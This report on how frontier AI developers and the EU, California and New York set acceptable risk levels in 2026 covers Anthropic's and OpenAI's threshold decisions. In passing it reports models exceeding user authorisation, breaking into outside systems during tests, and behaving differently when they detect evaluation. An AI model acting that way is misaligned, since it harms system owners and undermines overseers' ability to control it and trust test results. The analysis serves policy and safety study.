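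The evidence had become less reassuring since February. Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speedup of 2025, but it believed, Zinner reports, that its models had been "a key factor" in sustaining the faster trend. The distinction matters because the policy's threshold for automated research depends on how much of any acceleration AI causes.

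Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also raised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap in its filters, but neither rating rose above "low". It rated the risk from automated research "low" as well. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes that rating as unchanged since February but held with less confidence. METR's summary of the February report gives the earlier rating as "very low". If that is correct, this rating rose too. In May, METR (2026) objected that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

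#### How the argument works

Anthropic argues for its misalignment verdict by breaking the danger into parts, assessing each of them and combining the results. It treats the other two dangers less formally. An invented version shows what the method can do. Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model with a harmful aim (1 in 50), a position in which that model could do great damage (1 in 20), and a failure to notice in time (1 in 10). The combined risk is

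1/50 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/10,000.

If an incident shows that the company would fail to notice half the time, the last figure becomes 1 in 2 and the risk rises to 1 in 2,000. Staff can use the method to see which assumption new evidence should change. The list of dangers is incomplete, which matters because the method doesn't account for routes to catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous systems. One source is the saturation of its best tests of AI research ability. Another is that Claude may act differently when it detects or infers that it is being evaluated, which Anthropic warns investors about in its share prospectus, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). If a model recognises tests, its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in actual use.

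Under its policy, Anthropic judges whether benefits justify the risks, so a worse risk rating need not change its decision. Suppose "very low" meant a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of ten million deaths, and "low" meant a 1 in 10,000 chance. Moving from "very low" to "low" would raise expected deaths from 100 a year to 1,000, but the 5,000 lives saved in the earlier example would still be five times that number. So a tenfold increase in risk would pass the same test, unless the company had also set a limit on the risk itself.

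Anthropic continued to release models after the August report, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It also disclosed Model 2, an internal system that it has no plans to release. Model 2 is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Under a rule that applied only to releases, the public might never have learned that Model 2 existed. Mowshowitz had doubted that periodic risk reports would be worth much, but he changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

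Less than a month after Anthropic rated all of these risks low, its chief executive called for slower development. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced over the preceding months that investing in risk prevention was not enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up. The two positions are compatible because the August ratings cover models that existed by 15 July, while Amodei was worried about how quickly new ones were arriving. If capabilities are improving quickly, a low rating for current models is weak evidence about the risks of the following spring's models.

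### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's case involved the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level.

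On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached this conclusion the previous night, after a few days of internal tests and on the advice of experts. The announcement included no test scores. OpenAI described the evidence as preliminary and continued testing. On 1 September, it designated the model Critical.

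Before it was sure, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, added monitoring, and said that it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. It let work that met the new requirements continue. In the framework, OpenAI had promised a halt until it had specified safeguards for Critical models. Letting work continue was consistent with that promise only if the new requirements were those safeguards, in which case OpenAI would have specified them only when it needed them.

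The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement and two days after the designation. OpenAI thus judged the remaining risk low enough for a restricted release. The version for ordinary users refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the full cyber capabilities.

Two of the claims that the framework accepts for deliberate misuse fit this arrangement: that most users cannot obtain the dangerous help, and that those who can are trustworthy. The verdict therefore applies only to Astra with its restrictions in place. OpenAI also believes that advanced models should help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers discover them, so it had a reason to give some people access to the model's full abilities.

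The defensive argument depends on defenders having a head start over attackers. Suppose that trusted testers use the model to find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the software's makers repair 900 of them before attackers have a comparable model. Attackers will then find 100 flaws still open instead of 1,000. But if one attacker obtains the full model on the first day, defenders have no head start over that attacker, and the model makes things worse. Restricting access is therefore a safeguard that the defensive benefit also depends on.

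This reasoning is fairly strong for the risk of outsiders misusing Astra. It is much weaker for the risk of a model taking harmful actions nobody asked for, because refusing dangerous requests doesn't prevent those actions. This risk is more serious when the model can attack systems without human help. OpenAI's framework requires separate claims about this risk, which are harder to support.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026

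OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved the release in late September. Since the earlier Astra was already at the Critical level, the open question about GPT-6.1 was probably more about how it behaved and how well OpenAI could control it than about whether it had crossed a threshold.

The main evidence came from internal tests, in which the model did not reliably stay within what its users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. An assistant with this fault might carry out a task correctly but also change files or contact systems unrelated to it. That is a nuisance in a weak model, but the same fault could lead to an attack in a model with Critical cyber abilities.

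OpenAI rejected the model. Saachi Jain told the Associated Press that it "didn't quite meet the bar", the plainest public statement by a developer that a finished model had failed an acceptance decision. Her reason concerned sufficiency and had little to do with the capability thresholds. OpenAI has not published the bar, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

The delay was short. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, according to a headline listed beside Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news article. OpenAI may have corrected the fault in those weeks, or it may have accepted a similar model under tighter restrictions or by a lower standard. Outsiders could have told which if OpenAI had published a requirement, such as a maximum rate of unauthorised actions in a described set of tests.

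Still, OpenAI gave up a planned release in a competitive market because of how the model behaved in tests, with no report of harm to anyone outside the company. If OpenAI had treated its safety review as a formality, it would probably have released the model with a warning.

### Anthropic in November 2026

In November, Anthropic declared that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. It then paused some of its work. Anthropic did not present the pause as a consequence of crossing the threshold, though news reports tended to conflate the two.

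Anthropic's view of whether AI was doubling the pace of progress shifted within about two weeks, mostly in documents for investors. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold.

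Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that Mythos went only to vetted organisations. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the next day's filing, it declared the threshold met. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns the expected course of the company's research.

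A forecast is a sensible basis for this decision because benchmark scores show a faster trend only after the research that produced it is finished, so a company that waits for the scores will always respond late. But a forecast is also harder to check, and Anthropic did not state which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

#### What the declaration activated

According to Techkoll, the Financial Times reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market debut that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. GovAI explains that at this threshold Anthropic commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that the company calls "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic says that missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on it, but this part of the policy does not oblige it to stop.

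At least one of these projects was already complete. Anthropic had aimed to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target. The commitment had therefore led to work before the threshold was reached, so the declaration added less than the word "activated" suggests.

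Anthropic did not say in the filing whether it considered the remaining risk acceptable. It said it was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. Zinner notes that Anthropic had also removed an earlier statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. He found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Critics thought this response far too weak. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improving AI was their competitive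 advantage. At the Nasdaq opening the next day, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He compared the company to a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour, could now go at 200, and chooses to go at 90.

#### The pause of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using any newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, in addition to the delay to pre-training described earlier.

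Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists these steps as voluntary actions. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he regards them as experiments, not permanent commitments. He argues that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on what developers do. On that view, a delay is worthwhile if the company uses it to lower the risk. Anthropic plans to add more than 100 staff to those it has already moved to safety and security work, and says it has found and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems.

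The dates are evidence that the training delay did not result from crossing the threshold. As *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out, Anthropic told investors on 26 October, 15 days before the declaration, that it had "recently" postponed pre-training by more than a month to protect its weights better. The same evidence of fast progress may have led to both decisions, but crossing the threshold did not in itself require a delay. The promises to delay in Appendix A also depend on competitors.

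How much the steps slow Anthropic down is another matter. Suppose that the company makes progress at twice the normal rate and then stops all work for six weeks. Over a year it still makes

(52 − 6) × 2 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.77

years' worth of normal progress. The real effect is smaller, since postponing one stage of training leaves other research free to continue.

The 14-day wait also delays research only slightly. If a new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, using the old one for another 14 days loses 14 − 14/1.2, or about 2.3 days of progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lose 10 to 15 days. The main value of that longer period would be giving staff time to examine a model before it helps build its successor. Tech Trenches notes that alignment, safety and security work are exempt from the 14-day wait, and that Anthropic itself decides which research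 is exempt.

According to the same commentary, Anthropic kept selling its existing products during the pause. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and the 5.2 models came out ten days before the share offering. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the pause alongside mounting criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community. Tech Trenches notes that the rise in the company's shares that day may be partly unrelated to the pause, because a major index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes, which forced some funds to buy it.

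#### The reaction in December

Amodei wrote in his essay that nobody can reduce the risks of AI to zero, "but with the right choices, we can make them very small". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (1 December 2026), Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, he concludes that slowing down for that long would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

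In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Amodei's position assumes careful engineering and moderate caution can reduce AI risks to acceptable levels. Mowshowitz accepts that this is largely true of present systems but doubts that it will remain so. A six-week delay may improve safety a good deal if Amodei is right, because a few months of work on security and alignment could remove much of the danger, but it would help very little if Mowshowitz and Lifland are right. Neither side can settle this with evidence from current models, because they disagree about models that do not exist yet.

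### Incidents before release

Several of the most serious known failures in 2026 happened before anyone had decided to release the model involved. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face. The Korea Times reports that Claude models also gained unauthorised access to third-party computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations that an outside partner ran for Anthropic. None of these incidents caused harm close to the scale that the safety frameworks exist to prevent, but they showed that models could reach real systems from tests that were supposed to be closed.

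Anthropic initially identified three such incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the company had not fully answered several questions, including whether it could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. Anthropic's later total was four.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer that ran a million similar tests would expect about 21 incidents. As with failures per flight hour, a low rate per run does not keep the total low unless someone limits the number of runs. The rate is also a minimum, because it counts only the incidents the review found.

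The acceptance decisions in the companies' frameworks mostly did not cover this stage. OpenAI's test for a model at the High level and Google's test for misuse both apply at release. Anthropic's risk reports include models it uses internally, but a new model can go through a lot of testing between two reports.

Evaluations are a particularly difficult gap. To find out whether a model can attack well-protected systems, a developer has to let it try, usually with its normal refusals weakened or removed. Applying the thresholds therefore requires a risky activity when the developer knows least about the model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had underestimated the model, so a decision based on the model's expected ability could also have been wrong. It would be safer to assume that a new model may be considerably more capable than its predecessor until tests show otherwise, and to secure the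 tests accordingly.

Outside testers make responsibility harder to assign. Anthropic's four incidents occurred in evaluations run by a partner, so the decision to accept the risk involved two organisations, and the owners of the affected systems had no say in it. In August, OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to its own testing partners for high-risk work. A recommendation is weaker than a condition of access, which would let the developer withhold a model until the partner had met it.

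Both companies have since moved part of the decision to an earlier stage. According to its November statement, OpenAI now reviews models before research, employee use and release. Diario TI reports that Amodei wants the law to make developers assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. If such a rule had applied in July, OpenAI would have had to justify the protections around the test before it began. That might have prevented the breach, unless the assessors shared the mistaken view of what the model could do.

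### Whether thresholds change behaviour

The clearest effect of thresholds has been on safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 4 protections that earlier models did not have, because its policy did not allow it to release a model that might have crossed the threshold without them. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra within a day of deciding that it could not rule out the Critical level. Both companies acted on uncertain evidence, when a company without a rule would find it easiest to wait. The safeguards were also feasible. Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 seven months before it needed them.

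Thresholds have had much less effect on whether a model is released. Opus 4 and Astra were both released with extra safeguards, Astra within four weeks of the first warning. This is by design, because the policies treat a model with safeguards as acceptable. The release decision therefore depends entirely on the safeguards, and the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters shows how a company can satisfy its own rule on paper without having the protection the rule assumes.

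Longer delays depended more on judgement. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in tests. These decisions suggest that the companies' leaders were willing to accept some losses for safety, but are weak evidence that a threshold would have made them do so.

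Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best test of the difference between a fixed consequence and a flexible one. Before February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the policy required the company to stop training at a certain level of capability unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Even the lower threshold for research ability required an affirmative case that identified the risks from misaligned models and explained how Anthropic had mitigated them. In November, Anthropic crossed the remaining threshold, and a set of projects and reports followed under the policy.

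Holden Karnofsky had predicted that staff would report danger more honestly if doing so did not force the company to stop. The November declaration fits his prediction. Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the line, based on a forecast it could have kept private. But it made the declaration in a prospectus, and a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal penalties. Securities law may therefore have encouraged this candour as much as the change in the safety policy did.

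## What the law requires, and whether it sets the level

Securities law can punish a company for misleading investors about a risk, but it does not limit the risk. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York similarly set no acceptable level of risk. The developer sets its own thresholds and explains them. New York passed a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable risk", under which a court could have decided what level of risk was acceptable, but repealed it about three months later.

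### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that arise from the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but sets no limit on either.

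Companies can comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald chaired the drafting of the part on severe risks, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The chairs assumed this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company first identifies a model's systemic risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It then estimates the probability and severity of each risk, which it can express in words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers. Finally, it compares the risks with acceptance criteria it has written itself.

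For the four compulsory risks, these criteria must include measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities, so a company can't run out of thresholds as its models improve. The company must also justify how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

The chapter does not define "acceptable". Its glossary defines acceptance criteria as the criteria companies use to decide whether risks are acceptable, so the meaning depends on the company's own document. A company could choose a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million and follow the same steps.

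METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) sets out risk tiers and safeguards that, METR notes, the Code does not prescribe. A model reaches one cyberattack tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that stops most malicious attackers from stealing its weights. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities. The document aims to meet the requirements of both the Code and California law, but METR says it does not believe the example framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

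#### Safety margins and the duty not to proceed

When a company applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that people might get around or switch off.

The size of the margin can decide the outcome. Suppose that a company's limit for the pathogen model is 1 in 10,000 a year. In tests, its safeguards stop 95% of attempts, which brings the risk down from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, so the model passes. If the company allows for attackers who are better than its testers, and assumes that the safeguards stop only 85% of attempts, the risk is

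1/1,000 × (1 − 0.85) ≈ 1/6,700 a year,

and the model fails. Under the Code, the margin must be "appropriate", and the company decides what that means.

A company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. If necessary, it must also restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it from the market.

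This duty extends to development and internal use, so it covers more than the companies' own release tests. Google, for example, exempts further development from its test for misuse. During development, though, a company can rely largely on lighter checks, such as automated tests at chosen points in training. It must complete the full assessment only before it puts the model on the market or when circumstances change materially.

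CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies choose their own level of risk but stresses that they must define it in advance, which it argues keeps them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The Code gives less protection than this suggests, because it sets no minimum gap between updating a framework and releasing a model. A company must approve its framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, but it can change the framework after that. Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4. A company could still do that under the Code, though it would have to record how and why it made the change and give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, the new text within five business days.

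#### What the AI Office receives

For each model, the company sends the AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. The report must cover the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires.

The company must submit the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later, but the company must send without delay an interim version that gives its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office therefore does not approve models in advance, and its officials may first read the justification after the model is publicly available. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication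 is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

#### Models that resemble earlier ones

A company does not need outside evaluators or a public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

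A reference model has usually gone through the full assessment itself. But a model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without that assessment, provided that the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, would meet the date condition.

This exception is the closest the Code comes to setting a level, since it presumes that the models of mid-2025 were acceptable. The presumption rests on the kind of comparison with existing risks that Fischhoff criticises. The exception also does not cap risk, because a company can still sell a more dangerous model if it completes the full process and finds the risk acceptable.

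Small increases could also accumulate. If a company used each new model as the reference for the next, and each scored 2% higher than the last, the tenth new model would score 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22 times as high as the original. The company would have to argue at every step that the increase was immaterial, but it would not have to compare the tenth new model with the original.

The Code has stricter rules on comparisons with rivals' models than some company policies do. A developer can use a rival's model as a reference only if it has sufficient information about the model's design, abilities and safeguards, which it will rarely have for a closed model. However, a model is exempt from the security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it will cover more capable models as open-weights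 models improve.

#### When outsiders must test a model

If a model does not qualify as similarly safe or safer, independent external evaluators must test it in addition to the company's own staff. These evaluators must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

The company can go ahead without evaluators if it searched for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. When evaluators do take part, their findings do not bind the company, which only has to report whether and how the findings influenced its decision.

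### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

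With these powers, the Commission could in effect decide what is acceptable. If officials reject a company's justification, the company may have to add safeguards or take the model off the market, even if the model meets the company's own criteria. But officials have no published limit to compare with the company's estimate, so they would have to explain why a risk was too high without citing one.

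They would also need enough expertise to challenge the company. When the Code appeared, its chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, warning that employees constantly faced urgent deadlines and that nobody was assigned to follow frontier developments. An understaffed office will struggle to show that a company's justification is wrong, though it can easily check that a report contains one.

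### California and New York

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

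This definition sets a minimum size for the harm, but unlike HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people, it doesn't set a maximum likelihood. It therefore determines which risks a company has to manage, but not how far the company must reduce them.

The definition does set one baseline, by excluding the risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broad, general-purpose AI model. The exclusion can therefore cover information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot.

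A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it defines its thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews whether those safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses one extensively internally. It may revise the framework, but must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for these frameworks.

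The final text still contains no standard of unreasonable risk. The nearest phrases are in the legislature's findings, which mention "reasonable precaution" and say that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but neither phrase creates a duty. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

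#### New York's lost standard

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further than SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) noted before either bill became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Cooley covers the main differences in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

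| | California SB 53 | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries covered | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Ban on deploying a model that poses unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

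The ban did not state a level of risk either. According to an article on JD Supra, a legal commentary site, the Act left the meaning of "unreasonable" to later regulation or litigation. The Future of Privacy Forum listed the ban under "strict liability", under which a defendant is normally responsible however careful it was. But the word "unreasonable" suggests something closer to negligence, where the care a company took matters a great deal.

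American courts often judge negligence by asking whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose an extra safeguard would cost $200 million a year and prevent 250 of the pathogen model's 500 expected deaths. If a court valued each death at $2 million, the benefit would be $500 million, and releasing the model without the safeguard would be unreasonable. If the safeguard prevented only 50 deaths, the benefit would be $100 million, and the company could leave it out. A court that reasoned this way would make the final judgement instead of the company. But it might still allow a model with 450 or more expected deaths a year, because the test concerns the next precaution and not the total risk.

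The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, keeps none of this. The amendment, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaced the original article with one that largely copies California's. Developers define their own thresholds, and the state can fine them for not following their own frameworks. A large developer must file a disclosure statement before deploying a frontier model in New York, but the statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, not risk.

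The amended Act creates a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, including rules that require further reporting. Since the Act gives the office no standard of acceptable risk to apply, this power looks better suited to getting more information than to setting a limit.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, the kind of check that New York dropped. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both from September 2026, also concern outside assessment of AI and the people who carry it out. Audits make it harder for a company to ignore its own rules, but if the auditor's standard is the company's own framework, the company still chooses the level of acceptable risk.

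### How the law changed company texts

OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it maintains under the European Code. It keeps this document separate from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic, too, keeps its compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

California can fine a company for breaking its official framework. That rule might not cover a promise that appears only in OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework, such as its rule for releasing models with High capability. The state could still act if OpenAI had made a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

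Companies have a fair reason for this separation, since a developer that can be fined for missing its own targets may stop publishing ambitious ones. A separate safety policy lets it promise more than the law requires and revise its methods without risking a penalty each time. But the state may be unable to enforce the more demanding policy.

The Code requires measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has published none. The Code also requires the involvement of independent evaluators unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI says only that it "may" obtain their input. The public version of OpenAI's framework is a summary, so the complete version may meet both requirements. If it does not, the AI Office could object without having to decide how much risk is acceptable.

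### Who should choose the level

The European Code and SB 53 both give reasons for leaving much to developers. The Code's introduction describes the search for the best safety methods as "an evolving challenge" and encourages companies to develop better ones. California's legislature wanted to draw on the industry's expertise and balance the technology's benefits against its risks. It also expected disclosure to produce evidence and strengthen companies' incentives to behave well. On this view, a government that set a limit now would be guessing, but it could write a better rule after a few years of risk assessments and incident reports.

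*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues instead that national law should require reasonable safeguards and bar the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, as the original RAISE Act did. The government could then act against companies that fail to protect the public. The group also criticises SB 53 for being hard to update and wants agencies to have the power to set and enforce formal standards. Koessler and colleagues likewise regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

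The dispute has become more pressing because the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws, as Cooley reports. If Congress replaced them with a law like SB 53, no state could restore a ban like New York's.

The argument for waiting is reasonable while estimates are poor, but laws that enforce each company's own framework penalise precise commitments. Suppose one company publishes a limit of 1 in 50,000 a year and then releases a model whose risk it estimates at 1 in 20,000. It has broken its framework and can be fined. A second company that releases an equally dangerous model after promising only to keep risk "acceptable" has probably broken nothing. A lawyer would advise either company to make the vaguer promise. The European Code requires companies to justify their acceptance criteria, which reduces this problem if the AI Office rejects vague answers. California and New York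 have no equivalent requirement.

A public standard would remove that advantage because both companies would face the same test. But a company could not be sure what "unreasonable" meant until a regulator or court had ruled, and for a rare catastrophe the first ruling might come after the harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes formal standards, which would give companies earlier guidance, though it suggests that these could draw on best practices from the industry's own commitments. If every company accepted too much risk, a standard based on their common practice would make that level official.

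## Whether outsiders can verify the judgement

California and New York mostly hold developers to frameworks the developers wrote themselves, so it matters whether anyone outside a company can check its work. An outsider could ask whether the company followed its policy, whether its evidence supports its estimate of the risk, and whether the level of risk it accepts is right. For the pathogen model, an auditor could confirm that staff completed every required test and try to reproduce the finding that safeguards stop 95% of attempts. Deciding whether the resulting risk of 1 in 20,000 a year is acceptable is still a value judgement, as in the earlier safety case.

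### The charge that developers grade themselves

A developer chooses its thresholds, designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also decides how much of the evidence the public sees. Critics quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compare this arrangement with asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis, or letting drug companies sell medicines without regulatory clearance.

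*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's staff, concludes that Google still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google's framework says the company may involve outside parties "as needed", but does not specify when, in what role or with what information. The Future of Life Institute has also criticised the lack of genuinely independent audits, and Anthropic would eventually like third parties to judge developers' safety arguments.

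Self-assessment can go wrong even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose that an estimate depends on ten judgement calls, such as how skilled the attackers are, and that on each call a reasonable person could choose a figure 1.3 times lower than the true one. A team that settled every call in the company's favour would underestimate the risk by a factor of

1.3¹⁰ ≈ 14,

so a risk of 1 in 20,000 a year would look like about 1 in 276,000. No single choice would seem unreasonable. An outsider with no stake in the release might settle some of the ten calls the other way.

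### Rating the policies from a distance

For the AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts grades each company, partly on its answers to a questionnaire. In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute invited companies to "showcase" additional information about how they manage risk. OpenAI's published answers (Future of Life Institute, 2025) list the outsiders who tested its o3 model: the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI said it gave them early versions of the model as well as the final release candidates.

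A company's answers give the panel details that the company might not otherwise publish. But the panel is grading that same company, and experts without access to its internal records have to take many of the answers on trust.

Other ratings assess the frameworks themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the assessment of twelve developers described earlier, the median company scored about 18% and could have tripled that by copying its competitors' best practices. But the score does not measure danger. A company could faithfully follow a detailed framework and still set its risk limit at 1 in 1,000 a year, and a company with a vague framework might never build a dangerous model.

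### Auditing compliance

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to hire a third party about once a year to assess whether it has kept its main procedural commitments. It says the reviewer will look at "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

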